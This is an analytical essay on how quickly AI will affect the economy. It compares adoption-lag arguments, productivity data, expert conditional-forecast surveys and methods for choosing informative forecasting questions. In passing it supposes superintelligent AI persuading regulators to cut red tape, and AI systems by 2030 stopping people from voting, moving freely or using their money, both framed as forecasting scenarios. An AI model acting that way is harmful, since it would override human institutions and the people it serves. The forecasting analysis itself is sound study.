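Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI's effects will take decades to unfold however quickly the systems improve. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own development, thinks AI will spread fast and eventually remove obstacles to its own adoption. Both expect AI to keep improving but disagree about how quickly it will affect society, so news of a better model does little to settle the argument.

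### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone in the way the atomic bomb was. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and its use soon helped to end a war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to disagree about whether a company has built AGI, and they expect little to happen on the day it is built.

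Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that AI does good or harm only when somebody uses it, and that a lot of work separates a new model from wide use. An article on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into two stages. Lawyers have to learn to use the tool well, and then firms, courts and regulators may have to change their rules, such as how firms bill for work that used to take an hour and now takes five minutes.

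Each stage limits the speed of change in its own way, and a better model relaxes only some of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor, restating their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that users' habits change slowly but predictably, while institutions may hardly change at all. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. On this view, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their thesis, and disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 should not have won it converts, though it did. In the terms used earlier, they think a capability surprise has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on the question of lags.

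A long lag differs from a bottleneck in that an earlier capability still brings the impact forward. Suppose impact comes 30 years after an AI assistant arrives, because reorganising cannot start without it. If the assistant arrives in 2025 instead of 2030, the impact moves from 2060 to 2055. A forecast for 2035 doesn't change, because both dates are far beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument includes both lags and bottlenecks. Training and redesign begin once the tool exists, while licensing reform may follow a timetable that has little to do with AI.

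Narayanan and Kapoor's account of GPT-5 contains evidence for both sides. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them, even though they were a click away. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on products. But use jumped when GPT-5 began switching users to these models automatically, so a software update removed most of the delay at once, without anyone retraining or reorganising.

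### How long earlier technologies took

The best-known measurements of adoption lags come from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who in 2010 fitted diffusion curves to data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

The 45-year figure is an average across countries, most of them far from where the inventors worked. It estimates when a country adopts a technology, which may be long before its economy looks any different. Adding 45 years to the release of ChatGPT and expecting AI's impact in 2067 would therefore be a mistake. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster. The average lag was over a century for steam and motor ships and under twenty years for personal computers and the internet. Extending that trend would suggest a short lag for AI. However, Comin and Martí Mestieri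 later found that while poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, they had been falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

American factories took decades to switch to electric power. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

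In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which brought small savings. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. The machines could then be arranged in whatever order the work required, in a lighter single-storey building, and a worker could stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners whose old factories were still sound had little reason to hurry. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power station opened, to the growth of electric motor capacity.

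The electric motor could also be used as a drop-in replacement, but that was the less valuable way to use it. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* draws a parallel with AI, saying that firms will probably have to change their practices and retrain their staff, and that some have already abandoned their first trials.

### Why early productivity figures can mislead

Measured productivity can even fall while a firm reorganizes around AI, and its later rise can overstate the gain. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units of output a month. It moves ten people to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops 10% because the statistics don't count the redesign as output. When the ten return and the firm makes 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third, although the lasting gain over the starting point is 20%.

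Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and climb the productivity J-curve. They used the stock-market value of firms to estimate the unrecorded investment that goes with computers, since investors will pay for good organisation even if a company's accounts do not list it as an asset. Counting this investment for both hardware and software, they estimated that US total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. RAND, the American research institute, adds that statisticians can also miss the effects of a new technology because they struggle to measure improvements in quality and the output of services.

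These issues had also come up in an earlier round of AI progress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by the same three economists, records that the error rate on a large test of labelling photographs fell from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016. In a talk with the same title, Syverson added that speech recognition's error rate had fallen below the human rate of roughly 5% in some settings, while the productivity figures were disappointing. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reports his explanation that technologies have usually taken a long time to bring benefits.

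A technology of little use would produce the same weak early productivity figures that the J-curve predicts. To use the J-curve as evidence, a forecaster needs a separate sign of the hidden investment, such as heavy spending by managers on reorganisation, and then a rise in productivity. A rise alone is not enough, because it can have other causes. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes older than generative AI and think most of the transition is still ahead. EIG, an American economic policy group, says in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that nobody can yet be certain whether the economy-wide data contain an effect of AI.

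### Firms, laws and the Federal Reserve

On 16 November 2026 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, heard many of these arguments at a conference in San Francisco. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists the economists Nick Bloom and Cecilia Rouse on a panel about how AI will reshape the economy. The economists' main message was that firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of AI adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). They described the use of AI as "wide but shallow", which is what David's history of electrification would suggest for a period when firms have bought a new technology but not yet reorganised their work around it.

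They also warned that white-collar workers may experience a "China shock", like the loss of American factory jobs after imports from China surged. Those losses were a modest share of the whole labour market but devastated particular towns. Even if AI spreads slowly on average, some people could therefore face sudden change, and forecasters should not assume that every occupation has decades to adjust.

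Marc Andreessen, an investor who co-leads the Fed's task force on jobs and productivity, made a version of the argument that relies more on legal limits. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that he divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". For this reason, he expects AI to disappoint both utopians and doomers.

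Erik Wexler, head of the hospital group Providence, offered a partial counterexample. Tools that transcribe appointments were saving some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. That is a large change in one of Andreessen's slow industries, and no law stopped it. But the tools may shorten doctors' workdays long before they increase the amount of health care, which will happen only if doctors see more patients in the time saved. That depends on things like staffing, appointment systems and what insurers will pay for.

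### Can AI shorten its own lag?

People who expect faster change reply that electricity is the wrong comparison. A factory owner in 1900 needed a motor, a power line and eventually a new building to use electricity, whereas a lawyer in 2022 needed only a web browser to use AI. Because people already owned computers and phones, AI companies could skip getting equipment to users, which was the slowest part of the spread of many earlier technologies.

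This seems right for the first use of AI but less so for heavy use. An AI system that works all day needs chips, electricity and data centres, which have to be built. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in this investment that has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise headline inflation. A second copy of an AI worker needs hardware even though it needs no training, so construction could become a constraint again just as firms start to want millions of copies.

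AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts more weight on how easily AI fits into existing jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They took this as a sign that medicine adopts AI slowly, and for good reasons. The AI Futures Project answers that a hospital had to buy that kind of tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can just ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions doing anything. Lawyers can likewise use a chatbot much as they would use a paralegal, without first redesigning the office.

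But the early motors also fitted in easily. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for red flags may catch some errors, but the hospital still runs the same appointments with the same staff. The 76% is evidence of how widely AI has been adopted, while the dispute is mainly about how deeply it is used and what effects it has. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent is a poor measure of importance. People spend a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could take a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. (Some journalists suspected that this happened with the American tariffs of April 2025, but the government denies it.) The point is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a survey of working hours would not capture this kind of influence.

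It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will determine the speed of change. That depends on whether bold adopters can take business from cautious ones, as they often can in software. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, told Warsh that the number of new businesses launching on its payments platform each week had doubled in a year, and Brown notes that start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs by itself. Start-ups also have no old systems to replace. David found the same pattern in electrification, where the first adopters were fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway.

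Even so, firms built around AI would take time to replace existing ones, and in health care they would also need a licence. If they had 1% of an industry's sales and doubled their share every two years, they would take about eleven years to reach half.

### Handing the integration work to AI

If the lag consists of work, AI might shorten it by doing that work. AI can already write the code that connects a model to a company's records, and a better system might also redesign the company's procedures, train its staff and fill in the regulator's forms. This differs from the historical cases, since an electric motor could not draw up plans for a new factory.

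How much AI can shorten the lag depends on what causes it. Suppose the eight-year lag in the earlier example consists of two years of building products, then three of retraining and reorganising, then three of settling the rules on liability. If AI shortens the first two stages by 80% but not the third, the lag falls to 0.4 + 0.6 + 3 = 4 years. An assistant that arrived in 2025 would then affect the labour market in 2029 instead of 2033. Improvements in AI's technical skill could not bring the lag below three years unless they also helped people settle the rules faster.

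So far, people do much of the work of integrating AI into organizations. OpenAI sends what it calls forward deployed engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they have worked with farmers on recommendations for pesticide use. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as AI companies quietly accepting that adoption is hard. But the engineers could also be learning how to do a job that a later model will take over. Tracking how many hours of human work each new customer needs would help show whether the need for them is temporary.

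Some of the delay comes from testing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could safely expand their trials only in small steps. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so no law of nature requires decades, and a future AI might learn from as little experience as a person does. This reply addresses how fast a machine can learn, but not how fast anyone can check what it has learned. Suppose human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. However quickly the software learned to drive, a fleet of automated cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before an observer could be 95% confident that it was safer. A bigger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but a regulator may allow one only after a small fleet has done well. This limit is much weaker for office work,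 where mistakes do less harm and a manager can see them within days.

### When AI does the research

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by governments, armed forces and above all AI laboratories, and its case does not depend on adoption by lawyers and doctors. Nearly every obstacle to diffusion is weak in the laboratories, which are lightly regulated and good at using AI, and whose staff can try a new model before anybody else. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further.

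There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in late 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, and they moved their forecasts earlier. The estimate covers one company and includes a guess about causes, so its error bars are wide.

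Whether a speed-up feeds on itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability gives a laboratory twice as much effective research labour, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. The whole infinite series would fit into

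12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

Physical limits would stop any real process before that, but the period leading up to those limits is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion. If the next doubling takes three times the work instead, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and the acceleration fades. A forecaster cannot tell which case applies from a 1.7-fold speed-up at one moment. Researchers also need chips to run their experiments, and doubling the supply of researchers does not double the supply of chips.

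Economists have versions of this argument for the whole economy. In a review of growth models, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek separate two effects of AI. It could let capital replicate itself, because firms could buy workers as they buy machines, and it could let capital improve itself by producing ideas. Today, investment adds machines but not people, and each extra machine adds less output because there are fewer workers to run it. If AI could do nearly all human work, the extra output could pay for more AI workers, which would produce more output and more inventions. In some models growth then settles at a higher rate, and in others it keeps accelerating.

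Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked in 2023 whether such a process could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year. They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

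An assistant that completes 41% of a set of self-contained freelance projects is a long way from substituting for nearly all labour, and the models give very different results when some essential task is left to people. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told Warsh that AI had made Affirm's engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. If developing features were a fifth of a firm's costs, that cut would reduce its total costs by 16%, and making features free would reduce them by 20%. As AI gets better at one task, that task accounts for less of the total cost, and the cost of everything else limits how far the total can fall. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowest sector limits an economy's long-run growth in the same way, and they point out that even in the Industrial Revolution growth averaged under 3% a year.

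Given this, Erdil and Besiroglu's argument holds only if very few tasks remain that AI cannot do. If the remaining tasks take as long as before, automating 80% of tasks can raise output to at most five times its original level, automating 90% to at most ten times, and automating 99% to at most a hundred times. On this arithmetic, most of the impact would come as the last few tasks are automated, so years of modest effects would be weak evidence against large effects later.

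*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies by how they affect productivity growth. A light bulb raises productivity until everyone has one, and then growth returns to its old rate. A dynamo keeps raising productivity for much longer because it makes further inventions possible. A microscope improves the process of discovery itself. Warsh leaned towards the microscope in San Francisco, saying that AI "could supercharge idea generation" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

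The two sides disagree most deeply about what a very capable AI could do to institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor say the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. History cannot settle this, because no earlier technology could try to persuade regulators. But history is a reason not to assume a short lag between capability and societal change for systems like those of 2026, which still depend on people to decide where to use them.

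### What could decide between the two accounts

Neither a new benchmark record nor a company's announcement that it has built AGI can settle the disagreement about how quickly people and institutions change once AI can do something. Both sides expect many more records, and a benchmark measures only what a model can do. A record does matter indirectly, because once AI can do a job, observers can start timing how long employers take to change that job.

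| Observation | If firms and institutions set the pace | If AI shortens its own lag |
|---|---|---|
| A new benchmark record | Likely | Likely |
| Many light users and little effect on productivity | Likely for years | Likely until AI can do most of a job unaided |
| Human work needed to install AI in each new firm | Falls slowly | Falls sharply as models improve |
| The gap between software companies and hospitals or schools | Lasts for decades | Narrows within years |
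| White-collar jobs once AI can do nearly all of the work | Most remain for many years | Many disappear within a few years |

The evidence in the lower three rows could change a forecast that the assistant's arrival could not. In the earlier example, the forecaster who gave the fixed-lag model even odds reached 50% for impact by 2035, and news about capability could not raise that further. Suppose installation work then fell sharply, and the forecaster thought this four times as likely if lags are short as if they are not. The odds would go from 1 : 1 to 4 : 1, and the forecast from 50% to 80%. Someone who had given the short lag only a 20% chance would go to 50%.

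Most of this evidence would be ambiguous. Installation might get cheaper because human consultants had gained experience, and hospitals might change quickly because a government rewrote the rules for unrelated reasons. Each side can also explain away a year of evidence against its view. The AI Futures Project can say that the systems were not yet good enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor can say that a few fast-changing industries do not represent the whole economy.

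The case in the last row is the hardest to explain away, and it may arise soon. When asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be pretty much like 2025. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because the first is about society and the second is about a capability. If such a system appears, Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that most office workers will still have jobs several years later, while the AI Futures Project's view implies that a great many will not.

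## How much do experts say a milestone would move them?

To learn how far a milestone would move experts, researchers can ask them for conditional forecasts, which predict one thing assuming another has happened. Suppose an economist expects economic growth of 2.6% a year if AI improves moderately and 3.3% if it improves rapidly. News that AI is improving rapidly should then raise that economist's forecast by at most 0.7 percentage points.

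*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts like these for the United States, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

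### Three versions of 2030

All participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. They gave each a probability and then forecast the economy under each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
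| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | A prize-worthy novel, and the negotiation of its contract |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
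| Economists' median forecast of annual growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than the salary of a suitable professional for the same hours, and the AI typically makes no more mistakes than people who do the task for a living. Most early demonstrations don't meet this standard. For instance, of the long software tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted in February 2026, only the four it solved reliably could have met it.

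Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating AI could delay its use. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years, even though economists on average assigned a combined 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress. The reason they gave most often was slow diffusion.

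The rapid scenario describes AI that beats people at most mental and physical work, yet no group's median growth forecast for it came close to the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu considered. The median AI expert forecast 3.7% for the years to 2030. For the late 2040s, the median forecast was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. These would still be large changes. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey.

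### Where the uncertainty comes from

Economists could be unsure about growth because they do not know how capable AI will become, or because they do not know what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated these sources of uncertainty by splitting up the variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean.

Imagine drawing a growth rate for 2030 by lottery. The first draw picks a scenario, using the economists' probabilities. The next picks an economist, and the last picks a growth rate from the range that this economist thinks possible in that scenario. Over many such lotteries, the growth rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Their variance has four parts:

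| | Due to differences between scenarios | Remaining once the scenario is known |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists | 0.3% | 16.1% |

The differences between scenarios account for 5.1% of the variance (the parts add up to slightly more because of rounding). A perfectly reliable announcement of the 2030 scenario would, on average, remove that same share. Disagreement about how capable AI will be accounts for 0.3%, while disagreement about growth at a given level of capability accounts for 16.1%. Most of the rest comes from economists' uncertainty about growth even after they assume a scenario.

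The 5.1% is easy to check. Growth is 3.3% in the rapid scenario and averages about 2.33% in the other two, a difference of 0.97 points. For two possibilities with chances of 14% and 86%, the variance between them is

0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² ≈ 0.113,

and dividing by the total variance, 1.49², gives 5.1%.

This check also shows a weakness in the method. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and with no scenario assumed, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Any difference between those two therefore counts as uncertainty within a scenario. Treating them separately, with the same medians, raises the share due to scenarios from 5.1% to about 8.5%.

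It would also raise the 0.3%, because economists disagree much more about slow progress than about rapid progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If these probabilities have a standard deviation of about 30 points, disagreement about capability would account for nearly 2% of the variance. That is several times the published figure but far below the share due to disagreement about effects.

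The imbalance is greater over longer periods. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about capability accounts for 0.2%.

### What a large update would do to growth

Now suppose a milestone arrives early and an economist raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%. This takes a likelihood ratio of about 6, the same as for the assistant in the first example. If the other two scenarios keep their relative odds, expected growth goes from

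0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × 2.33 ≈ 2.5%

to

0.50 × 3.3 + 0.50 × 2.33 ≈ 2.8%.

A large change of mind about AI has raised the growth forecast by about a third of a point, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of 1.5. Even complete certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 3.3%. (Mixing medians like this is an approximation. The true averages are probably a little higher, because some respondents thought very fast growth possible in the rapid scenario.)

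The chance of an unusual outcome changes more than the average does. Economists' forecasts have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points under rapid progress and 1.4 otherwise. If both follow bell curves around the growth rates above, the chance of growth over 5% a year rises from about 5% to about 11% with rapid progress. The milestone therefore matters more to a finance ministry worried about extremes than to one planning for the average, which could almost ignore it.

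The effect on work also takes longer to appear. For 2050, the median economist expects 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force after rapid progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 59.2% after slow progress. The same update lowers the expected share by about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly three million people at today's population.

An update like this may already have happened. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts that used the same scenarios in February 2026. The median economist in their own sample gave rapid progress a 10% chance, compared with 20% on the panel, but both forecast 2.5% growth for 2030.

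The economists' own conditional forecasts imply a rise of less than 0.2 points, which rounding could easily hide, so an unchanged growth forecast could still be consistent with their views on AI. The two samples also contained different people, so the comparison cannot show that any individual economist changed their mind about AI without changing their growth forecast.

### Reasons to doubt these forecasts

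The survey displayed a chart of past values beside each question. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to those values, which would make the scenarios look more alike than respondents believe they are. This strongly affects the size of the update. If economists had said 6% for the rapid scenario instead of 3.3%, raising that scenario's probability from 14% to 50% would raise expected growth by about 1.3 points. But an economist who thinks growth rarely departs from its historical rate has good reason to stay near the past values.

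The scenarios also combine abilities that may arrive years apart. One economist may read "rapid" as excellent software with clumsy robots, while another imagines both working perfectly. If they forecast different growth rates, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics when it is partly about AI. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it includes both AI that barely qualifies and AI far beyond that. Karger and colleagues reply that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This reduces the problem, but we still cannot tell from the responses what economists would expect if AI mastered office work and robots stayed poor, which is closer to what an early general-purpose assistant suggests.

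Cunningham (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which compares published forecasts and concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters mostly agree about how quickly firms adopt technology and how well AI can replace human services, but disagree widely about how capable AI will be. If so, a capability milestone should move growth forecasts a lot.

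Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). But the forecasters are often imagining different technologies. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, was estimating the effect of the AI use he considered realistic in the near term. Trammell and Korinek were studying what would happen if AI automated both production and research. Karger and colleagues accept that differences like this one partly reflect different assumptions about AI's capabilities.

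But in their own survey, respondents still disagreed widely when asked to assume the same AI. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 3.1% or less and another quarter forecast 10% or more. Disagreement about AI could explain that whole gap only if the experts interpreted "rapid" very loosely.

Both findings can be true of different people. Much of the gap between a cautious economist and an enthusiast at an AI company may be about how capable AI will become, and few of the most extreme enthusiasts seem to have taken the survey. Among the economists who did, most of the disagreement is about what effects AI will have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that a person can expect very capable AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly, so they don't fit on a single scale from sceptic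 to believer. Before deciding how far a milestone should move a forecast, it helps to ask what the forecaster would have predicted had they known the milestone would be reached. A person who already assumed excellent AI and predicted 2.5% growth has no reason to revise that forecast.

### Choosing what to watch for

A forecaster can also work out beforehand which news would matter most. Value of information is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast, averaged over the possible answers. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculated it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If U is the outcome of interest and c is an event that might shed light on it,

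value of information = P(c) × D[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not-c) × D[P(U given not-c), P(U)],

where the divergence between a new probability q and an old probability p is

D[q, p] = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

They then divided the result by the highest value any question could have, which is the value of learning U itself:

maximum = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

This gives the percentage of the uncertainty about U that answering the question should remove on average. A question can score badly because neither answer would change the forecast much, or because the answer is already almost certain, as with an event that would change the forecast greatly but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

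The forecaster who gave the fixed-lag and bottleneck models even odds initially put the chance of societal impact by 2035 at about 13%. An assistant had an 11.5% chance of arriving by 2025. If it did, the forecast would rise to 50%, and if it didn't, the forecast would fall to about 8.5%. By this measure, the question of whether an assistant arrives by 2025 scores 14% of the maximum.

Learning which lag model is correct would move the forecast to either 27% or zero, with equal chances, which is worth 26% of the maximum. Even before the assistant existed, this forecaster had nearly twice as much to gain from learning about lags as from learning about the assistant. After the assistant arrives in 2025, the lag is the only thing left to learn. Real observations would provide only partial evidence about lags, which would be worth less.

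### Asking experts what would change their minds

People who follow AI may not think of the most valuable questions on their own. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or catastrophic risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events, at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. Most people started with events that could happen by 2030, then moved on to later ones that would raise the risk further. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the final forecast would change if an event happened.

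The team turned these ideas into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters, who all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, spent about a minute on each question. The team used their answers to help choose a shorter list to forecast carefully. It compared the chosen questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

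The superforecasters would have learned more about extinction risk from seeing AI cause harm than from seeing it reach a capability milestone. The most informative question from the interviews asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and governments would respond ineffectually. On average, the answer would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction risk. The most informative of the popular questions, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, would remove 0.28%. Among the popular questions about capability milestones, a long-running bet on whether a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 scored 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

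The true advantage may well be smaller than ninefold. With only eight raters, one strong opinion could raise a question's average a lot, and for every question at least one rater said that the answer would tell them little or nothing. The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The team had selected most of them for seeming informative, partly using quick forecasts from the same eight people, but chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. Still, nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions, so popularity seems to be a poor guide to which questions are worth following.

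### Evidence that leaves both sides apart

All eight raters had taken part in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for it and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). One group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse of similar severity) by 2100, and the other group's was 0.12%. Neither group's forecast moved much towards the other's during the project.

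The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. This gives little reason to expect that the next few years will settle the argument.

Some evidence could even widen such a gap. In the conditional-trees study, experts gave AI-caused extinction an average probability of 16.8%, and superforecasters gave it 0.25%. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. On average, experts said a yes would multiply their estimate by 1.9, and superforecasters said it would multiply theirs by 13.4. That would take the experts to about 32% and the superforecasters to about 3.4%. The superforecasters would move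 far more in relative terms, but the gap between the groups would grow from about 17 percentage points to about 29.

Both projects concern extinction risk rather than AI adoption, so their best questions may not be useful for forecasting jobs or growth. For example, deaths caused by AI might make someone more worried about extinction but also lead them to expect slower adoption, if they think governments would respond with strict rules. But interviewers could similarly ask economists what event, with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2028, would double their forecast of AI's effect on employment.

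### Testing a bold forecast before its deadline

Interim milestones are most useful when a prediction is ambitious and its deadline is still some way off. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a prediction that observers could check before the deadline. Its author took powerful AI to include the ability to do virtually all AI research without human help, and gave it a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

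Anthropic had published few interim predictions. One came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The author considered this a poor milestone even if the prediction came true. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster when it was probably already writing most of the company's code. A high share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence of how much output has risen.

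The author instead worked backwards from a system that finishes training in March 2027, using a compressed version of the timetable in *AI 2027*. For the prediction to be on track, AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers about 1.8 times as productive by March 2026. By June it would have to make them nearly three times as productive and complete most engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September it would have to make them five times as productive, and by December it would have to do virtually all research engineering. The author expected much slower progress, with engineers about 1.75 times as productive at the end of 2026.

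The exercise is most useful for its updates, which the author wrote down in advance. If the June milestones were met, the author would raise the 6% to 15% and put even odds on powerful AI by the start of 2031. The increase from 6% to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8, which is small for a result so far ahead of the author's expectations. It is small mainly because a lot would still have to happen in the following nine months.

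Missing the milestones would have moved the author's forecast even less. If the author had given them a 10% chance, the forecast after a miss would have to be 5% for the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, to average 6%. Most of the original 6% would then come from the chance of a sudden jump later, which fits the author's view that powerful AI this soon would probably need an algorithmic breakthrough. By the value-of-information formula, the June test would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty about early 2027. It would be more informative about longer timelines, since steady progress at that speed would bring many later dates forward.

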